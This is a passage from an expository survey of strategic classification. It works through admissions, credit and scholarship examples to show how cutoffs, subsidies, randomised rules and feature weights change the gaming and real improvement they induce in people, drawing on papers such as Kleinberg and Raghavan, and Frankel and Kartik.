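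Hu and colleagues give a case in which the decision-maker chooses both the cutoff and the subsidy in its own interest. Natural levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in two groups of equal size, and acceptance is worth 1. Moving from $x$ to $y$ costs $c(y) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is $8\sqrt{x} + x$ for the low-cost group and $12\sqrt{x}$ for the high-cost group. Low-cost candidates are qualified at 0.4 or above, and high-cost candidates at 0.3 or above. The standards differ to account for social disadvantages that lower a group's scores without making its members less able.

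Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets the cutoff at 0.398. This classifies every high-cost candidate correctly but accepts unqualified low-cost candidates between 0.272 and 0.4. With a subsidy, the decision-maker raises the cutoff to 0.546, and high-cost candidates pay only 55.8% of their costs. This classifies every low-cost candidate correctly but rejects qualified high-cost candidates between 0.3 and 0.348. Mistakes fall from 6.4% of all candidates to 2.4%. A high-cost candidate at 0.35 is accepted either way, but pays 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it, which is almost the full value of acceptance.

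Hu and colleagues prove only that such cases exist, but they also give examples with linear costs and one in which the decision-maker counts a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. The harm comes from raising the cutoff. If the school had started with a cutoff of 70 and kept it, the same subsidy would have let in the 25 qualified high-cost candidates it had been rejecting, without harming anyone in the other group. Hu and colleagues say that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid the problem by keeping its decision rule the same when it introduces a subsidy.

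*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for subsidies that pay only for real improvement, such as classes that help a borrower get out of debt. People in its model can either improve or misreport their features. In simulations based on law-school, income and credit data, larger subsidies led more people to improve and fewer to misreport, and large ones narrowed the gaps between groups. A small subsidy could widen the gap in how many people improved, because at first only those with low costs, mostly from the advantaged group, could afford to use it. These findings are consistent with the earlier result because the decision-maker in this model keeps its rule fixed instead of tightening it in response to the subsidy.

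### The cost of an inaccurate rule

Hu and colleagues also found cases in which the decision-maker and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their features. But a school that responded by using only measures candidates can't alter could still make bad decisions, which hurt qualified people too.

A lottery is the extreme case. If the school in the original example, where each point takes everyone 1 unit of effort, gave out 400 places by lot, nobody would make any effort, but only 160 of the 400 qualified candidates would get in. A qualified candidate's expected benefit would be 4 units, compared with 8.75 under a cutoff of 70, after subtracting the average effort of 1.25 units.

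If places are scarce, qualified candidates can do worse under a cutoff of 60 than under one of 70. Suppose there are only 400 places, and the school draws lots among everyone who reaches 60. Because a place is no longer certain, only unqualified candidates within about 8 points of the cutoff make the effort to reach it. About 483 people still compete for the 400 places, each with an 83% chance. Qualified candidates lose about 1.7 units on average from the risk of missing out in the draw, more than the 1.25 they would lose through effort at a cutoff of 70. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about disaster aid, where people who game the rule use up resources that others need. If the school can take everyone who passes, unqualified entrants don't displace anyone, and the case for a higher cutoff depends on the harm they do to the school or to themselves.

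American colleges faced a version of this choice when they considered dropping entrance tests. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a college with a fixed number of places. A test gives the college more information about its applicants, but some capable students never take it because of the cost or other barriers. Without the test, the college must rely more on the rest of the application, which may favour students from schools it already knows. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinstated the SAT in 2022, saying its research showed that the test helped it identify disadvantaged students who lacked access to advanced courses.

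*Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) cites research which concluded that making tests optional before the pandemic did little to increase colleges' diversity or number of applications, and this gives critics of testing little support. The policies may have helped the colleges in public rankings, since students could keep low scores out of the average. Still, a test that predicts very little may not be worth the hundreds of dollars it can cost an applicant, and Milli and colleagues suggest that a university could reasonably drop it.

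Whether a higher cutoff is worth its burden depends mainly on whether Spence's condition holds, meaning that raising a score costs unqualified candidates more than qualified ones. If each point costs unqualified candidates 2 units and qualified candidates 1, a cutoff of 65 keeps out every unqualified candidate, and the social burden is only 0.31. If poor candidates, rather than unqualified ones, face the 2-unit cost, no single cutoff can avoid mistakes. The same two costs per point occur in both populations, and a school that sees only the scores may not know which population it faces.

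## Rewarding effort that raises true quality

When the school raised its cutoff to 70, the qualified candidates who raised their scores to reach it were no better educated as a result. But people also reach cutoffs by revising, practising or paying off debts, and most decision-makers want them to do more of this. Around 2019 some researchers stopped asking how to block gaming and began asking what kind of effort a rule encourages.

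A school can't directly reward the right kind of effort, because it sees marks and not the work behind them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three: more effective work, more teaching and harder work. The last two, coaching and cheating, may raise marks just as well.

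### A test and a project

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a candidate has a fixed budget of effort, $B$, to divide among several activities. Let $x_j$ be the effort spent on activity $j$, and let each unit of it contribute $\alpha_{ji}$ towards feature $i$. The decision-maker sees only the features,

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big), \qquad \text{where } \sum_j x_j \le B,$$

and publishes a rule that turns them into a score. Each $f_i$ increases with effort, possibly with diminishing returns. The candidate divides the budget so as to get the highest score. Holmström and Milgrom worried about useful work that nobody measures. Here the useful work does raise the measures, but so does the useless work.

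Suppose a student can spend an hour memorising old answers, which adds 3 points to a test mark, or an hour trying to understand the subject, which adds 2 points to the test and 2 to a project. The teacher gives the test a weight of $\beta_T$ and the project a weight of $\beta_P$. An hour of memorising then earns $3\beta_T$, and an hour of understanding earns $2\beta_T + 2\beta_P$. The student chooses understanding only if

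$$2\beta_T + 2\beta_P > 3\beta_T, \quad \text{that is, if } \beta_P > \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_T.$$

The project therefore has to count for more than a third of the total. Memorising is still the fastest way to raise the test mark, so if a teacher used only the test, students would do nothing but memorise.

Students can take shortcuts on projects too. If copying one from the internet adds 3 points an hour to the project mark, the teacher can also give the project too much weight. The table shows what a student earns from an hour of each activity when the test has a weight of 1.

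| Project weight | Memorising | Understanding | Copying | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | memorise |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | understand |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | understand |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7 | 7.5 | copy |

Any project weight between 0.5 and 2 works, including when the teacher sets a cutoff on the total. With equal weights and a pass mark of 40, a student starting from nothing needs 10 hours of studying to understand the material to pass, or more than 13 hours of memorising or copying.

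Understanding the material is the better choice, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark, because it raises both at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan say the same can happen on a website that ranks restaurants by reviews and number of visitors. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both figures.

### When a weighted sum is enough

Suppose an hour spent understanding the material added only 1 point to each mark. The student could gain the same two points by memorising for 20 minutes and copying for 20 minutes, with 20 minutes left over, so no choice of weights would make understanding worthwhile.

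Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. They define an activity's substitutability as the least total effort, spread over any activities, that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of that activity does. It is never above 1, because an activity can always replace itself. If it is below 1, a candidate who wants the highest score will never choose the activity. If it is exactly 1, some weights will lead the candidate to spend the whole budget on it. At the original rates, replacing an hour of understanding with shortcuts would take 80 minutes, so understanding has a substitutability of 1.

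The teacher never needs a scoring rule more complex than a weighted sum. On a graph with the test mark on one axis and the project mark on the other, 10 hours of memorising gives (30, 0) and 10 hours of copying gives (0, 30). Dividing the time between them gives a point on the straight line connecting those two results, such as (15, 15) for an even split. Spending the 10 hours on understanding gives (20, 20), which lies beyond that line, so another straight line can pass through (20, 20) with every other achievable result on its lower side. The slope of this second line gives the weights.

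If understanding gave only (10, 10), the student could raise both marks by splitting the time between the shortcuts. Any rule that rewards higher marks would then favour the shortcuts. The general proof uses linear programming and covers any number of activities and features. Diminishing returns and the size of the budget affect which weights are right, but not whether suitable weights exist.

This solves the problem for a teacher who already knows which effort to encourage, but finding the best mix of many acceptable activities may be NP-hard. The teacher also has to know how much each activity raises each mark and which activities produce learning. The wrong choice could do harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who has argued that if a child-welfare risk score counts a family's use of public services, families may avoid food stamps for fear of looking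 dangerous.

### Cause and effect

Miller and colleagues argue that nobody can design such incentives without knowing what causes what. Their software company, which scores applicants partly on open-source contributions, could be in either of these situations:

```
Contributing builds skill:     skill ← contributions → decision
Contributing reflects skill:   skill → contributions → decision
```

An arrow means that changing the first thing changes the second. In both situations, the skilled applicants are the ones with many contributions, so the company's past records may look the same.

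The formal argument starts with a hypothetical method that always finds a rule that encourages improvement, if there is one, and otherwise reports failure. Someone could run it on the company's data, treating skill as the quality to improve and contributions as the only thing applicants can change. If the method finds a rule, contributing must build skill, and if it reports failure, skill must lead to contributions instead. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal which one causes the other. But in general nobody can work this out just by observing people, so the method must rely on causal knowledge from somewhere else.

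The proof assumes that, for every arrow in the causal graph, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. It implies that a strong correlation and a plausible story aren't enough to design a good incentive, but a company can still run an experiment to find one. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which rewards for punctuality failed, despite their plausibility, to raise productivity.

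Knowing the causal arrows isn't enough either. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet an exam can make people study, because studying is often the easiest way to raise the mark. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which $X$ raises quality, quality raises $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. Candidates can change either feature, at a cost that includes a term $k\,ab$, where $a$ is the change in $X$ and $b$ the change in $Z$. With the other costs suitably scaled, average quality changes by exactly $-k$. The same arrows and rule can therefore raise or lower quality. If $k = -0.5$, raising one feature makes it easier to raise the other, and average quality rises by half a point. If $k = 0.5$, candidates let $X$ slip while they work on $Z$, and average quality falls by half a point.

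### Choosing a cutoff to raise quality

A government that sets standards for drivers may care less about who passes than about how safely everyone drives afterwards. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, looked for the rule that leads to the highest average quality after people respond. In their model quality is a weighted sum of features, only some of which are visible, and the cost of a change is proportional to its size. For a cutoff on a weighted sum of the visible features, the improvement is

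$$\text{gain} = (\mathbf{w}_g \cdot \mathbf{w}_f) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{distance moved}].$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_f$ is the direction that raises quality fastest and $\mathbf{w}_g$ is the direction the rule rewards. Both have length 1, so their dot product is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average distance counts everyone, including the many people who have already passed or are too far below the cutoff to try.

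In the school example, the cutoff's position hardly matters by this standard, because natural levels are evenly spread and candidates climb the same total distance at any cutoff from 10 to 100. When people are unevenly spread, the best cutoff may look odd. Haghtalab and colleagues give a case with three equally important features, one of them hidden. Everyone starts at 0 on the first visible feature. Suppose people are spread evenly from −10 to 10 on the second, and anyone will move at most 1 unit to pass.

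A cutoff of 1 on the first visible feature alone produces 20 times as much improvement as a rule that weights both visible features equally, though it measures quality less accurately. The single-feature cutoff gets everybody to move a full unit. Equal weighting is the natural choice because the two features contribute equally to quality, but it leaves only about 7% of people close enough to the cutoff to try, and they move half a unit on average.

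It also passes everyone, so it would be useless to a school with limited places. Improving people and choosing between them can conflict. In this model, the conflict is specific to cutoffs. If the reward rises steadily with the score, the best weights are the visible features' contributions to quality, however people are spread. For cutoffs, Haghtalab and colleagues give an efficient method that achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible improvement, provided that the features contain some random noise and a computer can find where people are most crowded.

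Adding an easier target can reduce total improvement. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) models a training school that sets several target levels. All effort in the model produces real improvement, and each student aims for the nearest target above them that they can reach. Take two students at 50 and 54 who can each gain up to 10 points. With a single target at 60, they improve by a total of 16 points. If the school adds a target at 55, both students stop there, and the total falls to 6.

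It is risky to design targets for each group separately and then offer them all. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if everyone can improve by the same amount and there are only a few groups, some set of targets gives every group a fair fraction of the most it could have achieved with targets designed for it alone. When people's capacity to improve differs, there may be no such set.

### Should a rule use only causes?

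If candidates improve by changing what causes quality, one option is to score them only on features that cause it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They consider a lender that can see applicants' income and education. Income affects whether applicants repay, but education predicts repayment only because education and repayment both depend on social background, which the lender can't see.

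Suppose applicants from comfortable backgrounds will repay if they earn at least 40, while others will repay only if they earn at least 50. Incomes between 40 and 50 are therefore ambiguous. The lender sets an income cutoff of 50 and ignores education. If applicants are willing to raise their income by up to 10, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 50 and can then repay. Those who started below 40 stay where they are and would have defaulted, so the lender makes no mistakes.

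The lender would still make no mistakes if applicants were willing to raise their income by 15, because the extra people who reached 50 would also repay. Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based on causes can be this robust whenever the ambiguous range is limited and candidates will go far enough to cross it. If applicants would raise their income by only 5, the lender would turn away some people with incomes between 40 and 45 who would have repaid. The school's cutoff of 70 is much more fragile, because the school would admit everyone above 55 if candidates would climb 15 points instead of 10.

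In many real cases the hidden background will matter at every income. Góis and colleagues show that a rule based on causes still has an advantage when the lender has only old data to learn from. Its loss after applicants respond stays below a fixed limit, whereas the loss from a rule that uses every feature can be arbitrarily large. The loss can grow this way because they measure it with cross-entropy, which penalises a confident wrong forecast without limit, while the share of wrong decisions can never exceed 100%.

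Stricter rules do not always burden candidates. A borrower who games their way into a mortgage may later lose the house. If such losses are large enough, candidates as a whole can be better off when the lender anticipates their responses, because some of them switch from gaming to real improvement. The losses don't always have to exceed the value of the loan for this to happen. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, some of which use real data for the observed features, not from observing borrowers' behavior.

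Following the advice means discarding information. American credit scores have traditionally counted "authorized-user" accounts, credit cards that a person may use without being liable for the bill. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes companies that charge applicants $1,000 to $2,000 to be added, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept account. It cites research by Brevoort and colleagues that found one such account lifts 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category, even though their ability to repay hasn't changed.

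In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might break a fair-lending rule, the company gave the accounts less weight instead. Brevoort and colleagues found that leaving them out made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but made scores significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, including those who had not used the loophole.

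Taken literally, the advice would also rule out exams, since marks are an effect of knowledge. A cause may also be a poor guide if people change it only briefly. Kühne and colleagues cite a study of car insurers that set premiums by monitoring drivers for a limited time. The drivers changed their behaviour while the insurer was monitoring them, which made the predictions worse.

### Effects that candidates can't tamper with

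Kühne and colleagues propose a less drastic choice of features, called the stable blanket. It contains the causes of the outcome, the effects of the outcome that candidates can't tamper with, and anything else that influences those effects. For example, the blood test results that now rank patients for liver transplants are effects of liver disease, not causes, but a transplant centre can hardly manipulate them.

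Among rules that avoid effects candidates can tamper with, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest expected error whatever candidates do. It is therefore at least as accurate as a rule based on causes alone, if candidates respond to both in the same way. But candidates respond to the rule they face, so Kühne and colleagues had to prove the comparison again for particular kinds of candidate. The stable-blanket rule is still at least as accurate when candidates want to make the predictions as wrong as possible, or when they want a high score and weigh it against the effort or money it takes. When candidates have other aims, the rule based on causes alone can be more accurate.

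The stable blanket isn't always the best choice, because a feature that candidates can change only slightly may be well worth keeping. Suppose half of all candidates are qualified and the only evidence is a test that is always right unless the candidate tampers with it, in which case it is wrong 10% of the time. The stable blanket excludes the test, so the decision-maker can only give every candidate a 50% chance of being qualified, and the average squared error is 0.25. A decision-maker who kept the test and could see which candidates had tampered with it would have an error of at most 0.09.

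Kühne and colleagues also tested their approach on a physical device, a tunnel with coloured lights and sensors. They predicted a yes-or-no outcome derived from one sensor while a program altered the settings of two others to lower the average prediction. The program succeeded when the predictions used every feature, and those predictions were the least accurate when it had many settings to choose from. Predictions based only on the light settings were safe from this manipulation. Adding two sensors that the program couldn't alter made them more accurate and kept them safe.

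A causal diagram based on the device's partial documentation had suggested that the light settings were enough. The measurements contradicted it, probably because of a hidden influence such as background light. Getting the causes right was hard even for a laboratory device, which supports Miller and colleagues' warning. But the researchers' method found the better set of features without a diagram, by looking for relationships that stayed the same under three different sets of conditions. Because the method needs data from more than one set of conditions, a school with records from only one admissions system couldn't use it.

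### When some of the effort is real

A decision-maker often has to set a cutoff without knowing how much the candidates' effort will raise their true quality. Suppose that in the school example each point gained raises true quality by half a point. At a cutoff of 60, a candidate who climbs from 52 to 60 is admitted with a true quality of 56, which is still unqualified. At 65, the lowest candidate admitted starts at 55 and reaches a true quality of exactly 60, so the school makes no mistakes and has 450 qualified students instead of 400. At 70, the school also makes no mistakes, but the 50 candidates between 55 and 60 give up and stay unqualified.

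*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves a similar result for a model in which people who raise their features become as likely to be qualified as those who already had them. With a single feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. With several features, the best rule that treats every response as gaming is at least as accurate as the best rule that ignores responses. A school that can't tell how much of the effort is real would therefore be safer with a cutoff of 70 than 60, though it may miss a chance to help people improve.

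The researchers compared trained versions of these rules on four real datasets and one artificial one, simulating how people would respond. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were wrong after these simulated responses.

| Data | Ignores responses | Assumes all gaming | Expects improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| Home-equity credit | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
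| Law school | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| ACS (income) | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| Artificial | 36.6 | 21.1 | 6.3 |

On the ACS data, 2,310 people became qualified under the rule designed on the assumption that people would improve, compared with 725 under the rule designed on the assumption that they would game it. The law-school row gives reason for caution about the "safer" choice, because the theorem compares the best possible rules, and a rule trained on real data can fall well short of them.

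A bigger reservation is that these datasets don't show anyone improving. In the simulation, anyone who raises a feature is assumed to gain the qualification that normally goes with it. That assumption is false for attic books, and Miller and colleagues say a designer must first answer the causal question of whether it holds for a given feature.

### Accuracy by discouraging people

If a rule can change how people behave, a decision-maker can also make its predictions more accurate by making people more predictable. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, shows that this can lead to a perverse result. In the model, the decision-maker announces its rule in advance, and people decide whether to comply with a standard, such as managing their debts well. The decision-maker then sees a noisy signal of what each person did and accepts or rejects them. Its only goal is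 to be right as often as possible, accepting those who complied and rejecting those who didn't.

Penn proves that the most accurate rule is always a cutoff, but sometimes one that accepts people *below* it. In the example, acceptance is worth 5 and the cost of complying varies between people, averaging 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1. Some people have a negative cost, meaning they would comply for no reward. The signal averages 1 for people who comply and 0 for those who don't, also with a standard deviation of 1. Penn gives the first and last rows of this table, and the other two follow from the same assumptions.

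| Who is accepted | Share who comply | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| signals above −0.1 | 81% | 79% |
| signals above 0.5 | 88% | 69% |
| nobody | 23% | 77% |
| signals below −1.4 | 13% | 80% |

Rejecting everyone is right 77% of the time, because only 23% of people comply when there is nothing to gain. Accepting only those with the very worst signals is right slightly more often. This rule accepts about 7% of people, nearly all of them by mistake, but it also gives everyone a reason not to comply. Compliance falls to 13%, so more of the rejections are correct, which outweighs the mistaken acceptances.

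The best ordinary cutoff is almost as accurate as the upside-down rule, and more than six times as many people comply under it. A decision-maker who wanted to maximize compliance would choose a cutoff of 0.5 and accept more mistakes. A lender is unlikely to adopt the upside-down rule, because lenders make their money from borrowers who repay. The danger is greater where a rule's designers answer only for its accuracy and someone else has to deal with the consequences of how the public responds.

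## Candidates who differ in their ability to game

In the school example, a cutoff of 70 admits exactly the qualified candidates, because every candidate is willing to raise their mark by the same 10 points to get a place. Real candidates differ more. Some can pay for coaching or know which tricks raise a mark, and others can't or won't use either.

Suppose that half the candidates at every natural level can't game at all, while the other half can still gain up to 10 points. At a cutoff of 65, the school accepts 25 unqualified candidates with natural levels between 55 and 60 who gamed their scores, and rejects 25 qualified candidates between 60 and 65 who can't game.

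| Published cutoff | Unqualified accepted (all can game) | Qualified rejected (none can game) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 65 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Between 60 and 70, each extra point on the cutoff keeps out five more unqualified candidates but also five more qualified ones, so the school misjudges 5% of the population at every cutoff in that range. Cutoffs outside the range are worse. At 55 or 75, for example, the school misjudges 100 candidates. It could avoid every mistake by setting a cutoff of 70 for candidates who can game and 60 for those who can't, but it doesn't know which candidates can game.

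### A gradual acceptance rule

The school could publish a chance of acceptance instead of a cutoff. Nobody with a score of 55 or less gets a place, everybody with 65 or more does, and in between the chance rises evenly:

$$p(s) = \frac{s - 55}{10}.$$

A candidate who scores 58 has a 30% chance of admission, and one who scores 60 has a 50% chance. The school makes the draw after it receives the scores, so candidates have to decide whether to raise their scores before they know the result.

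Between 55 and 65, each extra point raises a candidate's chance of a place by 10 percentage points. Since a place is worth 10 points of effort, that increase is worth 1 point of effort, which is exactly the effort the extra point takes. Nobody in this range therefore gains by raising their score. A candidate at 52 would lose by doing so, because the first three points don't improve their chance.

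Everyone therefore stays at their natural level. The 50 unqualified candidates between 55 and 60 have an average 25% chance of acceptance, so the school accepts 12.5 of them on average. The 50 qualified candidates between 60 and 65 have an average 75% chance, so it rejects 12.5 of them on average. That makes 25 mistakes, or 2.5% of the population, which is half as many as under the best cutoff. Nobody spends effort on gaming, whereas at a cutoff of 65 the climbers spent 250 points.

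The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Candidates are risk-neutral.** They value a 10% chance of a place at a tenth of a place. A candidate at 60 who would give more than 5 points of effort to turn an even chance into a certainty would climb to 65.
- **Candidates stay put when indifferent.** Everyone between 55 and 65 who can game is exactly indifferent. A cautious school could spread the rise over 11 points, from 54.5 to 65.5, so that climbing leaves them worse off. It would then make 27.5 mistakes.
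- **The school knows what a place is worth.** If a place is really worth 12 points of effort, everyone above 53 who can game climbs to 65, and the school makes 47.5 mistakes. That is still fewer than the 60 it would make with the best cutoff, but spreading the rise over 12 points would have kept the number down to 30.

Nobody moves under the gradual rule, so it makes 25 mistakes whatever share of candidates can game. A well-chosen cutoff makes no mistakes if either everybody or nobody can game. The gradual rule is more accurate than the best cutoff only when the share who can't game is between 25% and 75%.

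The gradual rule may still be preferable outside that range if effort matters as well as accuracy. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) defines a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified candidates spend on gaming. When everybody can game, a cutoff of 70 is 100% accurate, but qualified candidates spend 500 points of effort gaming it. That effort is equivalent to 50 places, or 5% of the population, so the cutoff's efficiency is 95%. The gradual rule's efficiency is 97.5%.

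Braverman and Garg prove that, with a single feature, at least one of the most efficient rules is one under which nobody gains by moving. They start from any rule and calculate each candidate's net gain after subtracting effort. At a cutoff of 70, a candidate at 62 puts in 8 points of effort for a place worth 10, a net gain of 2. A 20% chance of a place with no effort is also worth 2, so the new rule offers that chance directly. The switch never lowers efficiency, because the accuracy lost on qualified candidates is no more than the effort saved, and unqualified candidates become less likely to be accepted.

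The theorem requires that a given move take the same effort for everyone, that a move to a less qualified level take no effort, and that a direct move never take more effort than the same move in stages. It also requires the school to give effort at least as much weight as accuracy. A school that cares only about avoiding mistakes may do better with a cutoff.

Randomness can also improve accuracy when the scale has a ceiling. In another example from Braverman and Garg, half the candidates are qualified and have the top score of 2, and the others have a 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses up half the benefit of acceptance. The school can't raise the cutoff above 2, so any fixed rule ends up treating everyone alike and is right half the time. If the school accepts everyone with a 2 and a randomly chosen half of those with a 1, nobody gains by changing their score, and the school is right 75%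 of the time.

### Why higher stakes make scores less informative

Before the school published anything, a score of 65 meant a natural level of 65. With a published cutoff of 65, the same score may belong to someone who can't game and started at 65, or to someone who can game and started anywhere above 55. If a place became worth 20 points of effort instead of 10, the person who can game might have started as low as 45, and the best cutoff would result in 100 mistakes instead of 50.

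Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this problem in general. Candidates differ in their natural level, $\eta$, and in their gaming ability, $\gamma$, but an observer sees only one number, $x$. In Frankel and Kartik's leading example, each candidate chooses $x$ to maximise

$$s\,\hat{\eta}(x) - \frac{(x - \eta)^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\hat{\eta}(x)$ is the natural level that the observer infers from $x$, and $s$ measures the stakes. The cost grows with the square of the distance moved, and more slowly for candidates with a high $\gamma$.

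When the stakes rise, candidates with high gaming ability raise their scores more than the others do. Gaming ability then accounts for more of the difference between two scores, so the scores reveal more about $\gamma$ and less about $\eta$.

Gaming destroys information only when candidates differ in their ability to game. If everyone added the same 6 points, the observer could subtract 6. Even when candidates differ, no information is lost under Spence's sorting condition, where better candidates can raise the measure more easily, because the order of the scores then matches the order of quality.

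Frankel and Kartik also find that showing scores to more people can make the scores less useful to those who already had them. Suppose a second university starts using the same entrance test. A high score is now worth more, so candidates who can game the test do so more, and the first university learns less from the scores even though its own rule hasn't changed.

Brazilian universities adopted a national admission exam, the ENEM, at different times, which allowed a test of this theory. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) compared similar students who took the same exam either for admission to top universities or only as a check on their schools, depending on where they lived and when they took it. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider when admission depended on the exam, which fits the idea that wealthy students paid for preparation. But the paper also found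 that the scores became better at predicting how students did in college.

The finding is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's result, which concerns only information about the natural level. Whatever helps a student prepare for an exam, such as persistence or a family that can pay for tutors, may also help at university. If so, a score that mixes preparation with natural ability can predict university performance better than one that measures natural ability alone, though it also favours the rich.

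### Giving manipulable data less weight

Many decisions are matters of degree, such as the size of a scholarship or the interest rate on a loan. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly such a decision should depend on a score that people can game. Suppose a college sets each student's scholarship at

$$y = \beta x + \beta_0$$

and wants it to match the student's natural level. The weight $\beta$ is what a student gains from one more point. If raising a score from $\eta$ to $x$ costs $(x - \eta)^2/(2m\gamma)$, where $m$ measures how easy the test is to manipulate, the student climbs until the next bit of score costs as much as it brings in:

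$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

In an example with $m = 1$, natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In data from before any money depended on the test, scores equal natural levels and the right weight is 1. Once the college uses a weight of $\beta$, the variance of the scores grows to $1 + \beta^2$, of which only 1 comes from natural levels. A statistician who analysed the new scores would recommend a weight of $1/(1 + \beta^2)$, or 0.5 if the college had used a weight of 1.

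The recommended weight equals the weight in use only at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point, because a college using this weight would find no reason in its data to change anything. But the college would make smaller errors with a weight of 0.59. The table gives the average squared error for each weight, assuming the college sets $\beta_0$ to allow for the average amount of gaming.

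| Weight on the score | Error because gaming has blurred the scores | Error because the weight doesn't suit the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the test) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (from the old data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Using the weight that was right for the old data is now no better than ignoring the test. The fixed point is the best weight for the scores that result from it, but a lower weight leads to better scores. Lowering the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point would cut the error from blurring by about 0.0064 and add only 0.0004 from using the scores less well. Each further reduction removes less of the first error and adds more of the second, until the two effects balance at a weight of 0.59.

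Students who face a weight of 0.59 game less, so the new scores seem to justify a weight of 0.74. Raising the weight would bring the gaming back, so the college has to commit to 0.59 and keep it every year. The discount is moderate. When natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least 79% of the fixed point, however easy the test is to game.

Commitment can matter far more when the worst candidates game the most. Frankel and Kartik suggest this may happen with online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In the most extreme version of the model, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect.

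The result can reverse if the college also values gaming ability. With $m = 1$ and no correlation, the college should use more than the fixed-point weight once gaming ability makes up over 38% of what it is trying to predict. Brazilian universities may be closer to this case than the basic model assumes. The result can also reverse if the college wants students to work harder for the test. Frankel and Kartik considered only rules that change steadily with the score, so their theorem doesn't cover cutoffs.

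Competition makes the advice hard to follow. A single college that gave test scores too little weight would choose its students less well than its rivals, and would hardly reduce gaming, because students would still be preparing for the other colleges. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect admissions to be less accurate when more colleges compete, and they think government intervention might be justified.

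An alternative is to make the test harder to game. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that whether this reduces gaming depends on what the scores decide. When scores set wages or credit terms, a partly improved measure can increase gaming, because employers and lenders trust it more and so reward high scores more. This happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores. When a fixed number of places go to the highest-ranked candidates, a less gameable measure always reduces gaming on average.

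### Several features and machine-learned rules

A lender usually looks at more than one number. A borrower can lower the share of their credit limit they use by spreading spending over several cards, but can do little about the length of their credit history. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies how a company such as FICO should combine such features into a score when the bank that buys it sees only the score.

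A bank that saw every feature would have the same problem as the college. It might promise to rely less on card use, but once borrowers had stopped gaming card use, the bank would want to rely on it more. The scoring company can prevent this by hiding from the bank how much each feature contributes to a score.

The score must still be right on average, or the bank would adjust it, so the company must give some features less weight than seems justified afterwards and others more. It lowers the weight most on features that are very informative when nobody games them but that candidates differ widely in their ability to game. If everyone were equally able to game, no information would be lost and the company would have no reason to adjust the weights.

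The next table comes from solving Ball's equations for a simple case. History and card use are equally good guides to a borrower's quality, but borrowers differ twice as much in their ability to game card use as in their ability to game history.

| Situation | Weight on history | Weight on card use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Bank sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
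| Bank sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Bank commits to its decisions | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

If the bank could see the features behind the best score, it would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289, so the score counts history too much and card use too little. The score improves accuracy very little, since even a bank that can commit to its decisions recovers only about 5% of the accuracy lost to gaming. Ball proves that a suitable score almost always beats showing the bank everything, but not that the difference is large enough to matter. The theorem also assumes that the score is a weighted sum and that gaming ability is unrelated to natural levels.

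Ball finds no benefit from making these scores random when borrowers are risk-neutral, although randomness helped the school. This is because the bank can already lend slightly more to someone with a slightly better score, so randomness only adds errors. A school has to accept or reject each candidate, so it can respond gradually only by varying the chance of acceptance.

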